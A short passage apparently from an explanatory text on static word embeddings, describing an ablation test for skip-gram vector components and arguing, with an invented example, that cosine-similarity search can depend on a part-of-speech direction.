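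One could test the components in the 2016 ranking in the same way, by setting the top k components of every skip-gram vector to their averages and comparing the rise in the model's loss with the rise from doing the same to k random components.

Most people who download a static embedding never compute skip-gram's loss, so for them a component is used only if their own program uses it. A trained tagger can learn to ignore components that don't help it, but a search engine that compares words by cosine similarity can't. In the invented embedding, "bread" and "eat" have a cosine similarity of 0.93, which rises to exactly 1 after projecting out the direction that separates nouns from verbs. The search engine's similarity scores therefore depend on part of speech, even if nobody intended them to.
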